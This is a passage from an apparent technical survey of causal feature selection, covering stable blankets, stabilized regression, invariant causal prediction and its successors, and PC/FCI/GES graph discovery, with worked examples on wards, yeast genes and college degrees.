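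When only b differs, a method that compares only the mean of the label can wrongly accept the symptom by itself. Let v = 1, with b = 1 in one environment and b = 0.5 in the other. The best prediction from the symptom alone is 0.67·X2 in both, but its error is 0.67 in the first and 1.33 in the second. The predictions match because the two values of b multiply to ½, a coincidence of the kind that faithfulness assumptions exclude.

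### The stable blanket

The search for parents discards the marker even though its relation to severity never changes. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (Pfister, Williams and colleagues, 2019) introduced the stable blanket to keep such features. Let F be the set of children of the label whose mechanisms the environments change directly, together with the descendants of those children. The stable blanket is the smallest set of features outside F that, when conditioned on, makes the label independent of the other features outside F, according to the graph.

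With the graph in hand, one can construct it directly. Let C be the label's children that lie outside F. Then

SB(Y) = PA(Y) ∪ C ∪ (PA(C) \ {Y})

where PA(C) \ {Y} means the other parents of those children. In our example F contains temperature, C contains the marker, and the marker's other parent is arthritis, which gives dose, marker and arthritis. If a further feature depended on temperature, it would be in F too, even if its own mechanism never shifted. The construction assumes no hidden variables, no cycles and no environment that acts on the label itself. If no mechanism shifts, the stable blanket equals the Markov boundary, and if every feature's mechanism shifts, it equals the parents.

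An unshifted child is worth keeping because it contains information about the target that the target's causes do not. Two patients who receive the same dose may become ill to very different degrees, and only the effects of the illness show that difference. Adding the marker to dose lowers the error from 1 to 0.67. Adding arthritis as well lowers it to 0.5, because the predictor can then subtract arthritis's contribution to the marker.

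Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, make the same point with skin cancer in two populations with different skin tones. The causes of the disease form an invariant set. Adding a symptom unaffected by this difference keeps the set invariant and may improve prediction. They call the largest invariant set, which contains every feature outside F, the stable blanket. In our example, this definition would add exposure and time of day to the blanket. The two versions of the blanket predict equally well with unlimited data, but in a small sample the extra features add only noise.

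Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, prove that the stable blanket predicts at least as well as the parents in every environment that the assumed interventions can produce. In each of these environments, the predictor based on the stable blanket equals the mean of the label given all the features outside F, so no other function of those features, which include the parents, can have a smaller mean squared error. They also show that, under faithfulness, no invariant set contains a feature from F, so no invariant set is more predictive than the stable blanket.

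Patel's theorem doesn't apply to children like the marker because it assumes descendant activation, which rules them out. If no set containing a descendant of the label is invariant, the stable blanket is just the parents, and discarding all the label's effects doesn't reduce stable accuracy. Whether descendant activation holds in real environments is an empirical question, and it seems a strong assumption for something like a standardized blood test.

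Keeping the marker is still risky because the next ward may differ from the training wards. If a new ward used a kit that responded half as strongly to the illness, the old predictor's error would rise from 0.5 to 0.94, still slightly better than dose alone. If the kit did not respond to the illness at all, the error would be 1.75. Kühne and colleagues therefore note that even unlimited data from the training environments may not be enough to recover the stable blanket for a wider range of environments.

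### Stabilized regression

Pfister and colleagues' method for approximating the stable blanket without a graph is called stabilized regression. It works as follows:

1. Fit a regression of the label on each candidate feature set, using the data from all environments together.
2. Test whether the relation is the same in every environment, and discard the sets that fail.
3. Of the sets that pass, keep those that predict about as well as the best one. Resampling the data shows how large a gap chance could produce.
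4. Average the predictions of the remaining regressions with equal weights.

The method averages over sets because a test on limited data can easily accept a wrong set or reject a right one, and a predictor built on a single set has nothing to offset that mistake. Several sets may also be worth keeping. In our example, dose, marker and arthritis predict equally well whether or not exposure is included. Features that appear in many of the retained sets, or have large coefficients in them, are the most likely members of the stable blanket.

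Pfister and colleagues simulated 1,000 random linear models with ten features, four of which the environments shifted. The shifts in the new environments were up to ten times as large as those in training. In 542 of the models, the stable blanket and the Markov boundary were identical, so targeting the stable blanket offered no advantage, and most methods did about equally well. In the other 458, ordinary regression did not generalize to the new environments. Stabilized regression did, and with smaller errors than instrumental-variables regression, another method designed to withstand such shifts. All the models satisfied stabilized regression's assumptions, including that no environment acted on the label.

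The features that the stability test removes can also be interesting. The same team applied the method to protein levels of 3,939 genes in mouse livers, with low-fat and high-fat diets as the two environments. The label was the protein level of a gene involved in making cholesterol. They ran the method with and without the stability test to separate genes with a fixed relation to the label from genes whose relation seemed to change with diet. Many of the highest-ranked genes were already known to belong to the cholesterol pathway or a neighbouring one. Across seven pathways, the method usually recovered known members at least as well as its competitors, though simple correlation also often did very well on protein data. These results support the claim that the selected genes are related to the label, but they do not test whether the method correctly sorted them into stable and unstable ones.

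With hidden variables, there may be no invariant set at all, as in the earlier example of drug dose and fatigue. *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles* (Xiang, 2026) shows that when a stable set does exist, it may have to include features that are neither causes nor effects of the label, to compensate for the unmeasured variables.

Kühne and colleagues studied a laboratory device that shines coloured light past sensors at three positions. The yes-or-no label was computed from a sensor at the first position, and the interventions affected the sensors at the third. According to a graph based on the device's documentation, the stable blanket contained only the lamp's colour setting. Independence tests contradicted that graph, and the team suspected a hidden influence on all the sensors, such as background light. With that influence added to the graph, the stable blanket also includes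 the two sensors at the second position. A version of stabilized regression for yes-or-no labels selected exactly this larger set, using data from three environments and no graph. The larger set predicted the label better than the colour setting alone.

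## Invariant causal prediction: a bound on false causes

Stabilized regression looks for invariant sets in order to predict. Peters and colleagues had introduced the search for a different purpose, which was to find causes of the label while limiting the risk of naming false ones. Their method, invariant causal prediction (ICP), takes data from two or more environments and a significance level α, such as 5%. It works as follows:

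1. For every subset S of the features, including the empty set, test the hypothesis that S is invariant. The test must reject a truly invariant set with probability at most α.
2. Keep every set that the test does not reject.
3. Report the features that all the kept sets have in common. If no set passes, report nothing.

The last step is needed because several sets usually pass, and we cannot tell from the data which of them is the set of parents. A feature in every passing set is a parent, whichever of them that is.

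In the cause-and-symptom model with environments A and B, the only invariant set is {X1}, the dose of virus (see the earlier table). With unlimited data, the tests therefore reject the empty set, {X2} (body temperature) and {X1, X2}, so ICP reports X1, the true cause.

For real samples, Peters and colleagues give two tests for linear models. The first fits a regression to all environments but one and checks whether its errors on the remaining one are larger than chance would explain. The second, which is faster but approximate, fits one regression to all the data and checks whether the residuals (actual minus predicted labels) have the same mean and variance in each environment. For {X1, X2}, the residual variance is 0.54 in A and 0.81 in B, so the second test rejects the pair once the samples are large enough.

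### Why false causes are rare

Write Ŝ for the reported set and S* for the true parents, and suppose that the parents form an invariant set. If the test is valid at level α, then

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α

If S* passes its test, it is one of the sets that ICP intersects to get Ŝ, so every feature in Ŝ is also in S*. S* passes with probability at least 1 − α, so Ŝ ⊆ S* with at least that probability.

ICP may run thousands of tests, but it needs no multiple-testing correction because the proof depends only on the test of S*. Wrongly accepting another set can only shrink the intersection. In a small sample from A and B, for example, the test might fail to reject the empty set, and ICP would then report nothing. Scarce data therefore lead to missed causes rather than false ones.

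The theorem doesn't need faithfulness, which many algorithms for finding causal graphs assume. Effects that happen to cancel can make extra sets pass, but extra sets only shrink the output. The proof also doesn't require knowing which variables the environments changed. The bound holds even when the grouping into environments is crude. For example, merging two hospitals into one environment doesn't change the distribution of the label given its parents, although ICP may find fewer causes. With a single environment, the empty set is trivially invariant, so ICP makes no causal claim.

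The same proof works if S* is any other invariant set. We can interpret the output as causal only because we assume that the parents are an invariant set, and that assumption rests on the five conditions given earlier.

ICP also gives a range for the size of each feature's effect. It computes a confidence interval for the feature's coefficient in every passing set and reports the union of these intervals. If a set lacks the feature, the coefficient is 0. The ranges contain the true coefficients with probability at least 1 − 2α. One α bounds the probability of rejecting S*, and the other bounds the probability that an interval computed from S* misses the true coefficient.

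Peters and colleagues checked the bound on 100 kinds of random linear model, with 1,000 simulated datasets of each kind. At α = 5%, ICP kept the rate of false reports at or below about 5% for every kind of model, while every competing method had an error rate of 40% or more for some kinds. But LiNGAM, a method that learns the graph by assuming non-Gaussian noise, was best at recovering the exact set of parents for 54 kinds of model, compared with 23 for ICP.

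### When ICP finds every parent

A method that always reported nothing would satisfy the bound too, so it matters when ICP finds something. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Peters and colleagues prove that unlimited data identify all the parents under any one of these conditions:

- For each feature, some environment fixes that feature alone at a value other than its usual mean.
- For each feature, some environment changes the noise of that feature alone, by shifting it or changing its variance.
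- There are two environments, and in the second the noise of every feature changes at once, by random amounts.

The argument for the first condition is by contradiction. If a set that lacks a parent passed, its residual would be the label's own noise plus a weighted sum of features, with at least one nonzero weight. Among the features with nonzero weights, at least one, with weight α_k, affects none of the others. In the environment that fixes this feature alone at a value a, the rest of the sum doesn't change, so the residual's mean shifts by α_k times the difference between a and the feature's usual mean. The residual's distribution there therefore differs from its usual one, which contradicts the assumption that the set passed.

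The words "other than its usual mean" are necessary. Let Y be the temperature in a house, P the temperature outside and Q the heating, all measured from their averages:

P = N₁

Q = −P + N₂

Y = P + Q + N₃

N₁ and N₂ have the same distribution. In the first environment nobody intervenes, and Y = N₂ + N₃ because the heating offsets the weather. In the second, someone fixes P at 0, and Y is again N₂ + N₃. In the third, someone fixes Q at 0, and Y = N₁ + N₃. Y therefore has the same distribution in all three environments, so the empty set passes the invariance test and ICP identifies no parents, although P and Q are both parents of Y and each was fixed in one environment. Fixing the heating at 1 instead of 0 would have raised the average of Y by 1 and let ICP identify both parents.

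Coincidences like this are rare, and far fewer interventions can be enough. Peters and colleagues also prove that one intervention on a parent of the label almost always identifies all the parents if the others directly affect that parent and it affects none of them. Intervening on an effect of the label only rules that effect out as a parent, and intervening on a variable unconnected to the rest doesn't help identify the parents.

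### Genes and college degrees

Real data rarely satisfy all the premises, and how badly ICP fails depends on which one is false. If an environment changes the label's mechanism, no set is invariant (assuming faithfulness), and with enough data ICP returns no features. If a hidden variable affects both the label and a parent, the parents may fail the test while another set passes. Even then, Peters and colleagues prove that, under faithfulness, the features common to all invariant sets are causes of the label, though perhaps indirect ones. This guarantee does not hold with limited data, because the test may reject the parents and wrongly accept a set of non-causes.

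Their main application used the measured activity of 6,170 yeast genes in 160 samples of ordinary (wild-type) yeast and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. They took each gene in turn as the label and searched for genes that influence it, treating the wild-type samples as one environment and all the deletion strains as the other. To check a claim that one gene influences another, they held back the strain without the first gene. They counted the claim as correct if the second gene's activity in that strain was in the top or bottom 1% of its wild-type values. By this standard, 9.2% of random guesses are correct.

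Testing every set of genes was impossible, so the team first used boosting, a regression method, to pick ten candidates for each label, and then tested sets of at most three. They kept only results that identified a single cause. To guard against a wrong model, they also discarded a label unless its best-fitting set had a p-value above 0.1. Of the eight effects ICP reported that could be checked against the data, six were correct. Eight random guesses would include more than four correct effects less than 0.1% of the time. Among the eight strongest effects from each competing method, only one or two were correct.

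The results depend on the settings:

| Test | Method for picking candidates | Required p-value of best set | Correct effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster, on residuals | Boosting | 0.1 | 6 of 8 |
| Faster, on residuals | Lasso | 0.1 | 5 of 8 |
| Faster, on residuals | Boosting | 0.01 | 9 of 21 |
| Faster, on residuals | Lasso | 0.01 | 8 of 17 |
| Slower, on coefficients | Boosting | 0.1 | 3 of 4 |
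| Slower, on coefficients | Lasso | 0.1 | 1 of 1 |
| Slower, on coefficients | Boosting | 0.01 | 6 of 7 |
| Slower, on coefficients | Lasso | 0.01 | 3 of 4 |

(Lasso is a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero.) The share of correct effects is far above chance in every row, but it ranges from 43% to 100%, and the counts are small.

Two of the original eight effects counted as errors. The team had set α at 1% after correcting for the number of genes, so if every assumption had held, the chance of even one false effect would have been about 1%. The team suggests several explanations, including curved relations, hidden variables, deletions that disturbed other parts of the network, and true effects that their check missed. Whatever the reason, one shouldn't take the 1% literally for data like these. The check is also more lenient than the theorem, because deleting an indirect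 cause changes the label too.

The second application used observational data on 4,739 pupils from about 1,100 US high schools. The label was whether a pupil went on to earn a bachelor's degree. Peters and colleagues split the pupils into two environments by whether they lived within 10 miles of a four-year college. This split is legitimate because the distance came before the degree.

Of the 8,192 possible sets of recorded features, 1,565 passed. The empty set failed because pupils near a college and pupils far from one earned degrees at different rates. Only two features had a 90% interval that excluded zero. A higher achievement test score raised the chance of a degree, and having a father without a college degree lowered it. Both findings are plausible, but the analysis had no held-back experiment to check them against. It also assumes that distance has no direct effect on getting a degree,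 which is debatable because a long journey could itself discourage someone from enrolling.

### The bound does not extend to prediction

The theorem limits what ICP wrongly includes and is no help with what it leaves out. For prediction, the omissions can matter more. Take the earlier wards that differ in their patients' exposure to infected people but use the same masks, so that the causal graph is a chain:

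environment → exposure → dose → severity

Let dose = exposure + noise and severity = dose + noise, with independent noise terms of variance 1. Exposure has variance 1 on the first ward and 4 on the second.

| Feature set | Error of best predictor, first ward | Error of best predictor, second ward | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6 | No |
| Exposure | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Dose | 1 | 1 | Yes |
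| Exposure and dose | 1 | 1 | Yes |

Three sets pass. Two of them, {exposure} and {dose}, have no feature in common, so the intersection is empty and ICP returns the empty set however much data it has. The theorem still holds, because the empty set is a subset of the parents, but the empty set is not invariant. A predictor built from ICP's output would predict the average severity for every patient, and its error would grow with the variance of exposure. Dose alone would have given an error of 1 on every such ward.

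So ICP can discard an excellent stable predictor that appears in sets it accepted. For prediction, it makes more sense to choose the most accurate accepted set, as Rojas-Carulla and colleagues do. In this example, that set is dose, with or without exposure.

A partial remedy within ICP is to apply it only to the features in the Markov boundary. Mogensen and colleagues point out that, given unlimited data, this never identifies fewer parents than applying ICP to all the features, and sometimes identifies more. In the chain, the Markov boundary of severity is dose alone, so ICP tests only the empty set and {dose}, and reports dose.

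### Successors: curved relations

A linear test can reject the true parents when the relation is curved, as in the earlier example with Y = X1² plus noise, and then the bound no longer applies. If the noise is added to a curved function of the features, Peters and colleagues suggest fitting one flexible regression to all the data and comparing its residuals across environments. Otherwise, one can test directly whether the label is independent of the environment given the features. The theorem still applies with these methods, because its proof requires only a valid test.

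Finding a valid test is the hard part. Mogensen and colleagues note that with continuous features, no test of conditional independence can control false alarms in general and still have any useful ability to detect dependence. Practical tests must therefore restrict the kinds of relation they allow. *Efficient Identification of Direct Causal Parents via Invariance and Minimum Error Testing* (Nguyen and Sabuncu, 2024) reports simulations in which a linear test can sometimes identify the parents even when the relations are curved, but a test based on boosted decision trees is more accurate.

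### Successors: empty answers

The invariant ancestry search of Mogensen and colleagues avoids the empty answer in the chain by taking a union of invariant sets instead of an intersection. ICP's bound holds however many sets are wrongly accepted, but one wrongly accepted set can put a non-cause into a union. Ancestry search therefore needs a test that reliably rejects sets that are not invariant, and its error bound holds only in the limit of large samples. The main danger is that the environments barely affect the label, which leaves the test with little power to reject wrong sets, so Mogensen and colleagues continue only if there is overwhelming evidence that the empty set is not invariant.

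On the yeast data they required a p-value below 10⁻¹² for the empty set, which ruled out 3,631 of the 6,170 genes as labels. A search restricted to single genes then reported 23 pairs, of which 7 were correct. ICP reported 8 pairs, of which 6 were correct, so the search found one more correct pair and 14 more wrong ones. With a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵ or lower, more than 80% of the pairs were correct, but there were at most five of them.

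A researcher who can run experiments can also choose more informative environments. In the chain, intervening directly on dose makes {exposure} fail, because patients with the same exposure no longer have the same distribution of doses on every ward. Every set that still passes contains dose, so ICP reports it. In *Active Invariant Causal Prediction*, Gamella and Heinze-Deml (2020) work out how interventions affect which sets are stable and use the results to choose the next experiment. They aim to find the direct causes in as few experiments as possible, and their procedure keeps ICP's control of false reports.

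Nguyen and Sabuncu instead use accuracy to choose among the passing sets. Write MMSE(S) for the smallest mean squared error that any predictor based on S can achieve. Adding features never increases it, and once the parents are known, the label's other non-descendants contribute nothing. It follows that

MMSE(PA(Y)) ≤ MMSE(S)

for every set S that contains no descendant of the label. Their algorithm tests sets from the smallest to the largest and skips any set that contains one it has already accepted. It then returns the accepted set with the smallest error. In the chain it accepts exposure, with an error of 2, and dose, with an error of 1, and returns dose. Skipping the larger sets matters because a stable effect of the label, such as the blood marker in the earlier example, would otherwise win on accuracy.

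A faster version of the algorithm got 20 of its 30 most confident effects right on the yeast data. It did about as well as ICP on the first few effects and better on those further down the list.

Nguyen and Sabuncu also state a theorem that the algorithm finds all the parents if every test is correct and the environment affects every parent, at least indirectly. This is too strong. Suppose wards differ only in their patients' ages, age raises blood pressure, and both age and blood pressure directly affect severity. Age alone is then an invariant set, because patients of the same age have the same distribution of blood pressure on every ward. The algorithm accepts age, skips every larger set that contains it, and returns age without blood pressure. The proof assumes that no smaller set within the parents is invariant, which is false here. ICP would also report only age, so the newer method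 is no worse in this case, but it has no equivalent of ICP's error bound for finite samples.

### Successors: a probability for each set

ICP reports a list of features without showing how close the decisions were. A Bayesian version can give each set a posterior probability, meaning its probability in light of the data. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, start with a prior probability for each set S and multiply it, for every observation, by the ratio

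g(y | x_S) / p_e(y | x_S)

Here g is the distribution of the label given S, fitted to all environments together, and p_e is the same conditional distribution fitted only to the environment the observation came from. If S is invariant, g fits every environment about as well as the separate distributions do, and the ratios stay close to 1. If S is not invariant, the separate distributions fit better, and the product shrinks towards zero as observations accumulate. Rescaling the products so that they sum to 1 gives the posterior.

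For environments A and B, with equal prior probabilities and linear Gaussian fits, the posterior would be roughly as follows if we ignore sampling noise:

| Feature set | 20 patients per environment | 100 patients per environment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | less than 0.1% |
| X1 | 71% | 99.8% |
| X2 | 0.4% | less than 0.1% |
| X1 and X2 | 20% | 0.2% |

With 20 patients in each environment, ICP might well report no causes, since its test could easily accept the empty set. In the posterior, X1 is already the most probable candidate, followed by the pair.

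If several sets are invariant, adding patients does not concentrate the posterior on one of them. Wu and colleagues give a simulated example in which two environments leave the posterior divided between sets, and adding a third concentrates it on one. In the cause-and-symptom model, this can happen if two wards differ only in v, the variance of the dose. X1 and the pair are then both invariant and share the posterior probability. A third ward with a different b, the effect of severity on temperature, rules out the pair and leaves X1. ICP would already report X1 from the first two wards, because both sets contain it. If the first two wards instead differ only in b, the empty set and X1 share the probability. ICP then reports nothing, while the posterior gives X1 about an even chance of belonging to the invariant set.

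Wu and colleagues prove that the posterior concentrates on the true invariant set at an exponential rate, and faster when the environments differ more. The proof assumes that only one set is invariant, which is a severe restriction. Adding any non-descendant of the label to the set of parents leaves it invariant, so the parents can be the only invariant set only if every other feature is a descendant of the label. Accordingly, Wu and colleagues count every variable generated before the label as part of the true set in their simulations.

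They also show that when no set is invariant, the posterior concentrates on the set that comes closest, whereas ICP would reject every set if it had enough data. A 99% posterior probability is therefore no evidence that the invariance assumption is true, and one should check that separately.

On an updated version of the yeast data, with 262 wild-type samples, an approximate form of the method made 371 correct predictions and ICP made 67. The approximate method also had a larger share of correct predictions. Its 371 included only 27 of ICP's 67. The two searches were not quite equivalent, because ICP chose from ten preselected genes per label while the approximate method searched all genes. When Wu and colleagues also limited their exact method to ten preselected genes, it was less precise than the approximate one, so the wider search probably accounts for part of the gain.

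*Bayesian Hierarchical Invariant Prediction* (2025) offers a Bayesian alternative to ICP's test of invariance. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) uses a prior under which many features have no effect. It proves that the posterior concentrates on the true invariant set even if the model of the spurious features is wrong, as long as the invariant and spurious features differ clearly enough. *Predictive posteriors under hidden confounding* (2025) covers the case where no invariant set exists because of hidden variables. It computes a posterior for each feature's causal coefficient and counts the feature as a parent if the posterior lies far enough from zero.

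## Selecting features through independence tests

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) and its successors test only whether the label is independent of the environment given some features. Older methods test for independences among all the variables, reconstruct as much of the causal graph as the results allow, and use the graph to select features. This can reveal more, such as which features are effects of the label, but it relies heavily on faithfulness, which ICP's error bound does not need.

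### Removing and orienting edges

The best-known method of this kind is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It assumes that all the data come from one distribution and that no hidden variable affects two recorded ones. Colombo and Maathuis (2012), in *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning*, describe three steps:

1. Join every pair of variables by an undirected edge. Remove the edge if the two variables are independent, or independent given one neighbour, then two neighbours, and so on. Record the set that separated each pair.
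2. Find every case where A and C are both joined to B but not to each other. If B is not in the set that separated A and C, orient the edges as A → B ← C. B is then a collider.
3. Orient any remaining edge for which the opposite direction would create a new collider or a cycle.

Four variables from the earlier ward model form the graph dose → severity → marker ← arthritis. Arthritis is independent of both dose and severity, so PC removes those two edges. Dose and marker are dependent, but they are independent given severity, so PC removes that edge too. This leaves dose – severity – marker – arthritis. PC separated severity from arthritis without conditioning on the marker, so the marker is a collider, and PC orients severity → marker ← arthritis. Severity is not a collider, because PC had to condition on it to separate dose from the marker.

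PC has now identified the marker as an effect of the label, using a single environment. But the edge between dose and severity remains undirected, so dose could still be a cause of severity or another effect of it. If the data also included two independent causes of dose, such as exposure and ventilation, dose would be a collider between them. Step 3 would then orient dose → severity, because the reverse arrow would make dose a collider between exposure and severity as well.

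PC's first step conditions only on current neighbours because two variables with no arrow between them are always independent given the parents of one of them. This makes PC feasible for thousands of variables if each has few neighbours. Colombo and Maathuis restate the theorem that PC finds every edge, and every direction that the independences determine, if faithfulness holds and the independences are known perfectly.

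With real samples, PC relies on statistical tests, and wrongly removing one edge changes which conditioning sets it tests later. Its output can therefore depend on the order of the columns, as it did strongly in a dataset of yeast genes. Colombo and Maathuis reduce this problem by updating each variable's list of neighbours only after a full round of tests. PC's significance level controls how many edges survive but, unlike ICP's, does not bound the chance of selecting a false cause.

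### One distribution, several possible sets of parents

The undirected edge in the ward example would remain even with unlimited data. Let X, Y and Z be normal variables with variance 1 and correlations of 0.8 between X and Y, 0.5 between Y and Z, and 0.4 between X and Z. Three different graphs produce exactly this distribution, with suitable noise:

| Graph | Equations | X and Z independent? | Independent given Y? | Parents of Y |
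|---|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z (chain) | Y = 0.8·X + noise, Z = 0.5·Y + noise | No | Yes | X |
| X ← Y ← Z (chain) | Y = 0.5·Z + noise, X = 0.8·Y + noise | No | Yes | Z |
| X ← Y → Z (fork) | X = 0.8·Y + noise, Z = 0.5·Y + noise | No | Yes | None |
| X → Y ← Z (collider) | Cannot produce it | Yes | No | X and Z |

Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent. Two graphs are equivalent if they have the same edges, ignoring direction, and the same colliders of the kind PC looks for in step 2. The two chains and the fork are equivalent, so independence tests can't determine whether Y's only parent is X, its only parent is Z, or it has no parents. The Markov boundary of Y is {X, Z} in all four graphs. Under faithfulness, a single distribution determines the Markov boundary even when it doesn't determine the parents.

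A second environment can settle the question if we add the environment to the graph as a variable E that no other variable affects. Suppose E changes only the mechanism of X. If X causes Y, then Y depends on E but is independent of E given X. If Y causes X, then X is a collider between E and Y, so Y is independent of E until we condition on X.

### Hidden variables and score search

Hidden common causes can make PC's output contradictory. In a variant of the earlier example, the unrecorded severity of an illness affects both drug dose and fatigue, but the drug itself does not cause fatigue. A doctor's prescribing habits also affect the dose, and night shifts also affect fatigue. Prescribing habits are independent of fatigue, so PC makes dose a collider, with an arrow from fatigue to dose. Night shifts are independent of dose, so PC also draws an arrow from dose to fatigue.

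The FCI ("fast causal inference") algorithm interprets two such arrowheads as a hidden common cause. It starts with PC's edge removal and then runs further tests, because with hidden variables the set that separates two variables may include variables that are not neighbours of either. Where the independences allow, its output distinguishes causes, effects and pairs with a hidden common cause, and it marks the rest as undetermined. FCI usually leaves more undetermined than PC does, because it allows for more explanations.

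Greedy equivalence search (GES) replaces the tests with a score for how well a graph fits the data. The usual score is the Bayesian information criterion, which in its standard form is

log-likelihood − (k/2)·log n

for a model with k parameters and n observations. *Extremely Greedy Equivalence Search* (2025) describes how GES starts without edges, repeatedly makes the insertion that raises the score most, and then does the same with deletions. With unlimited data and a suitable score, it ends at the true class of equivalent graphs. GES can't separate the chains from the fork either, because they fit equally well with the same number of parameters. *Less Greedy Equivalence Search* (2025) notes that PC has similar guarantees.

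Interventions on known variables help a lot. In *TabCausal*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated 100 scenarios with realistic variable names and measured how well algorithms recovered the arrows, using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false and missed arrows. Without interventions, PC scored 0.65 and GES 0.70. GIES, which extends GES to use interventions, scored 0.88 when given interventional data with the changed variables identified.

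### When effects cancel

All these algorithms treat an independence as a missing arrow, which can be wrong when effects cancel. In the earlier example of the heated house, the temperature outside (P) has a direct effect of 1 on the temperature inside (Y) and an indirect effect of −1 through the heating (Q). The two effects add up to zero, so Y is independent of P even though P is one of its parents.

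PC removes the edge between P and Y in its first round of tests. Q was not needed to separate them, so PC makes Q a collider and outputs P → Q ← Y. In this graph, the inside temperature (Y) has no causes and affects the heating (Q), but P and Q are actually both parents of Y. PC therefore reports a parent as an effect, whereas ICP only failed to find the parents in this example.

The usual defence of faithfulness, as *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) explains, is that exact cancellation requires a coincidence. If the coefficients were drawn at random from a continuous range, the probability of exact cancellation would be zero. This argument does not fit the heating example well, because someone designed the heating to cancel the effect of the weather. The argument may also fail for biological systems that regulate themselves.

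Near-cancellation is a more common problem. If the heating offsets only 90% of the weather and every noise term has variance 1, the correlation between P and Y is 0.07. With 200 observations, a test at the 5% level would miss this correlation about 83% of the time, and PC would then make the same mistake as before. Ruling this out requires assuming that every dependence exceeds some threshold. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) shows that this stronger assumption can be quite restrictive even with three variables. *Estimating Joint Interventional Distributions from Marginal Interventional Data* (2024) says that newer work on neural and nonlinear methods has confirmed the problem.

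### A whole graph from three environments

If one extra environment can orient an edge, how many does it take to orient a whole graph? Earlier results for general nonlinear mechanisms required a number that grows with the number of variables. Montagna (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle*, proved that a base environment and two others can be enough for a graph of any size, provided the noise is Gaussian and the environments rescale it. Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, removed the restriction to Gaussian noise. Their theorem requires that:

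- The graph has no cycles, and no hidden variable affects two recorded ones.
- The functions that produce the variables are smooth, the same in every environment, and invertible, so that the recorded values determine all the noise values.
- A version of faithfulness holds.
- The noise of every variable changes in both extra environments, and the changes do not line up in a special way.

The idea is easiest to see with two variables. Let Y = X + N, where X has variance v and N has variance s. In one environment, with normal variables, the opposite arrow would fit equally well. Write p₀ for the density in the base environment and p₁ and p₂ for the densities in the other two. Differentiating log p₀ − log pₑ with respect to each variable gives

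D_Y(e) = (y − x)·(1/sₑ − 1/s₀)

D_X(e) = x·(1/vₑ − 1/v₀) − (y − x)·(1/sₑ − 1/s₀)

Suppose the variances (v, s) are (1, 1) in the base environment and (2, 4) and (4, 2) in the others. Then D_Y(1)/D_Y(2) = 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 for all x and y, while the same ratio for X varies with both x and y. This identifies Y as the effect. If v and s had changed by the same factors, both ratios would have been constant and the direction would have remained unknown.

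In general, the ratio for a variable that affects nothing else depends only on that variable's own noise, because the part that comes from its mechanism cancels. The ratio is therefore independent of all the other variables. An algorithm can find such a variable, remove it, and repeat until it has put all the variables in causal order.

The condition on noise also applies to the label, which makes it awkward for feature selection. In the example, the spread of Y at a given X differs between environments, so {X} is not an invariant set. The average of Y given X is still stable because the noise is additive, but with a general nonlinear mechanism the average can change too. So in the environments that identify the graph under this theorem, the parents of Y do not give a fully stable prediction of it. Montagna and Locatello show that one can detect when some noise terms have not shifted, but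 they leave open how much of the graph is identifiable in that case.

Montagna and Locatello tested an algorithm on simulated graphs of 3 to 20 variables, with 3,000 observations per environment. On a scale where 0 is a perfect causal order and 1 is the worst, its average error rose from about 0.1 for 3 variables to about 0.3 for 20. Four algorithms designed for a single environment did no better than a random order. The simulations used Gaussian noise, so they do not test the theorem's main advance. Montagna and Locatello offer the algorithm mostly as a check on the theory. Montagna's earlier algorithm handled linear graphs of up to 50 variables, but its nonlinear experiments used at most 5.

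### Selecting features without settling on one graph

Feature selection rarely requires knowing the whole graph. We only need to know that a set of features separates the label from whatever changes in the new environment, and this may be true in several graphs that differ in every other way. Magliacane, van Ommen and colleagues (2017) built a method on this observation in *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions*.

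They add environment indicators to the data as variables. One indicator, here called T, is 0 in the source environments and 1 in the target environment, where the features are known but all the labels are missing. The task is to find a set A such that Y is independent of T given A. The method cannot test this directly, because the data contain no labels with T = 1. It has to infer it from other independences under these assumptions:

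- No feature or label affects an environment indicator, and no hidden variable affects both an indicator and a feature or label.
- Faithfulness holds for the graph that includes the indicators.
- T does not act directly on the label.
- Any independence that involves the label and holds in the source environments also holds in the target environment.

Magliacane and colleagues allow hidden common causes among the features and the label. The assumption about T is strong, but they argue that some such assumption is unavoidable, because we could not detect a new mechanism for the label from the data. They consider the assumption reasonable for experiments that switch off a single gene other than the one whose activity we want to predict.

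To see how the inference works, suppose the old wards differ in their policy on masks, and we want to predict severity on a new ward from dose and temperature. Tests on the old wards give three results:

- Mask policy and severity are dependent.
- They are independent given dose.
- Mask policy and temperature are independent given severity.

Together, the first two results imply that masks affect severity only through dose, and that no hidden variable affects both dose and severity. If one did, patients with the same dose but different mask policies would tend to differ in that variable, and therefore in severity. The third result implies that temperature is not a cause of severity. If it were, temperature and mask policy would both influence severity, so they would be dependent among equally ill patients.

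We assume the new ward does not affect severity directly, so it can influence severity only through dose. Dose therefore separates severity from T. Several graphs remain possible because the tests do not determine whether the new ward changes dose or temperature, but dose is a safe choice in all of them.

If all the old wards treated fever in the same way, the method of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues would select dose and temperature together, as explained earlier. On the new ward, however, we can compare patients' temperatures with those of old-ward patients given the same dose. If they differ, the new ward must act on temperature. If temperature is also an effect of severity, the pair is unsafe. We can therefore learn from unlabelled data some of what we would otherwise have to ask a nurse on the new ward.

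Magliacane and colleagues use an automated solver for this reasoning. Their method ranks feature sets by their error in the source environments, then runs the solver on each in turn to check whether the set separates the label from T. The solver may prove separation, disprove it, or do neither. Because real test results can conflict, the method uses the first set for which the solver finds more evidence for separation than against it. If there is no such set, the method makes no prediction.

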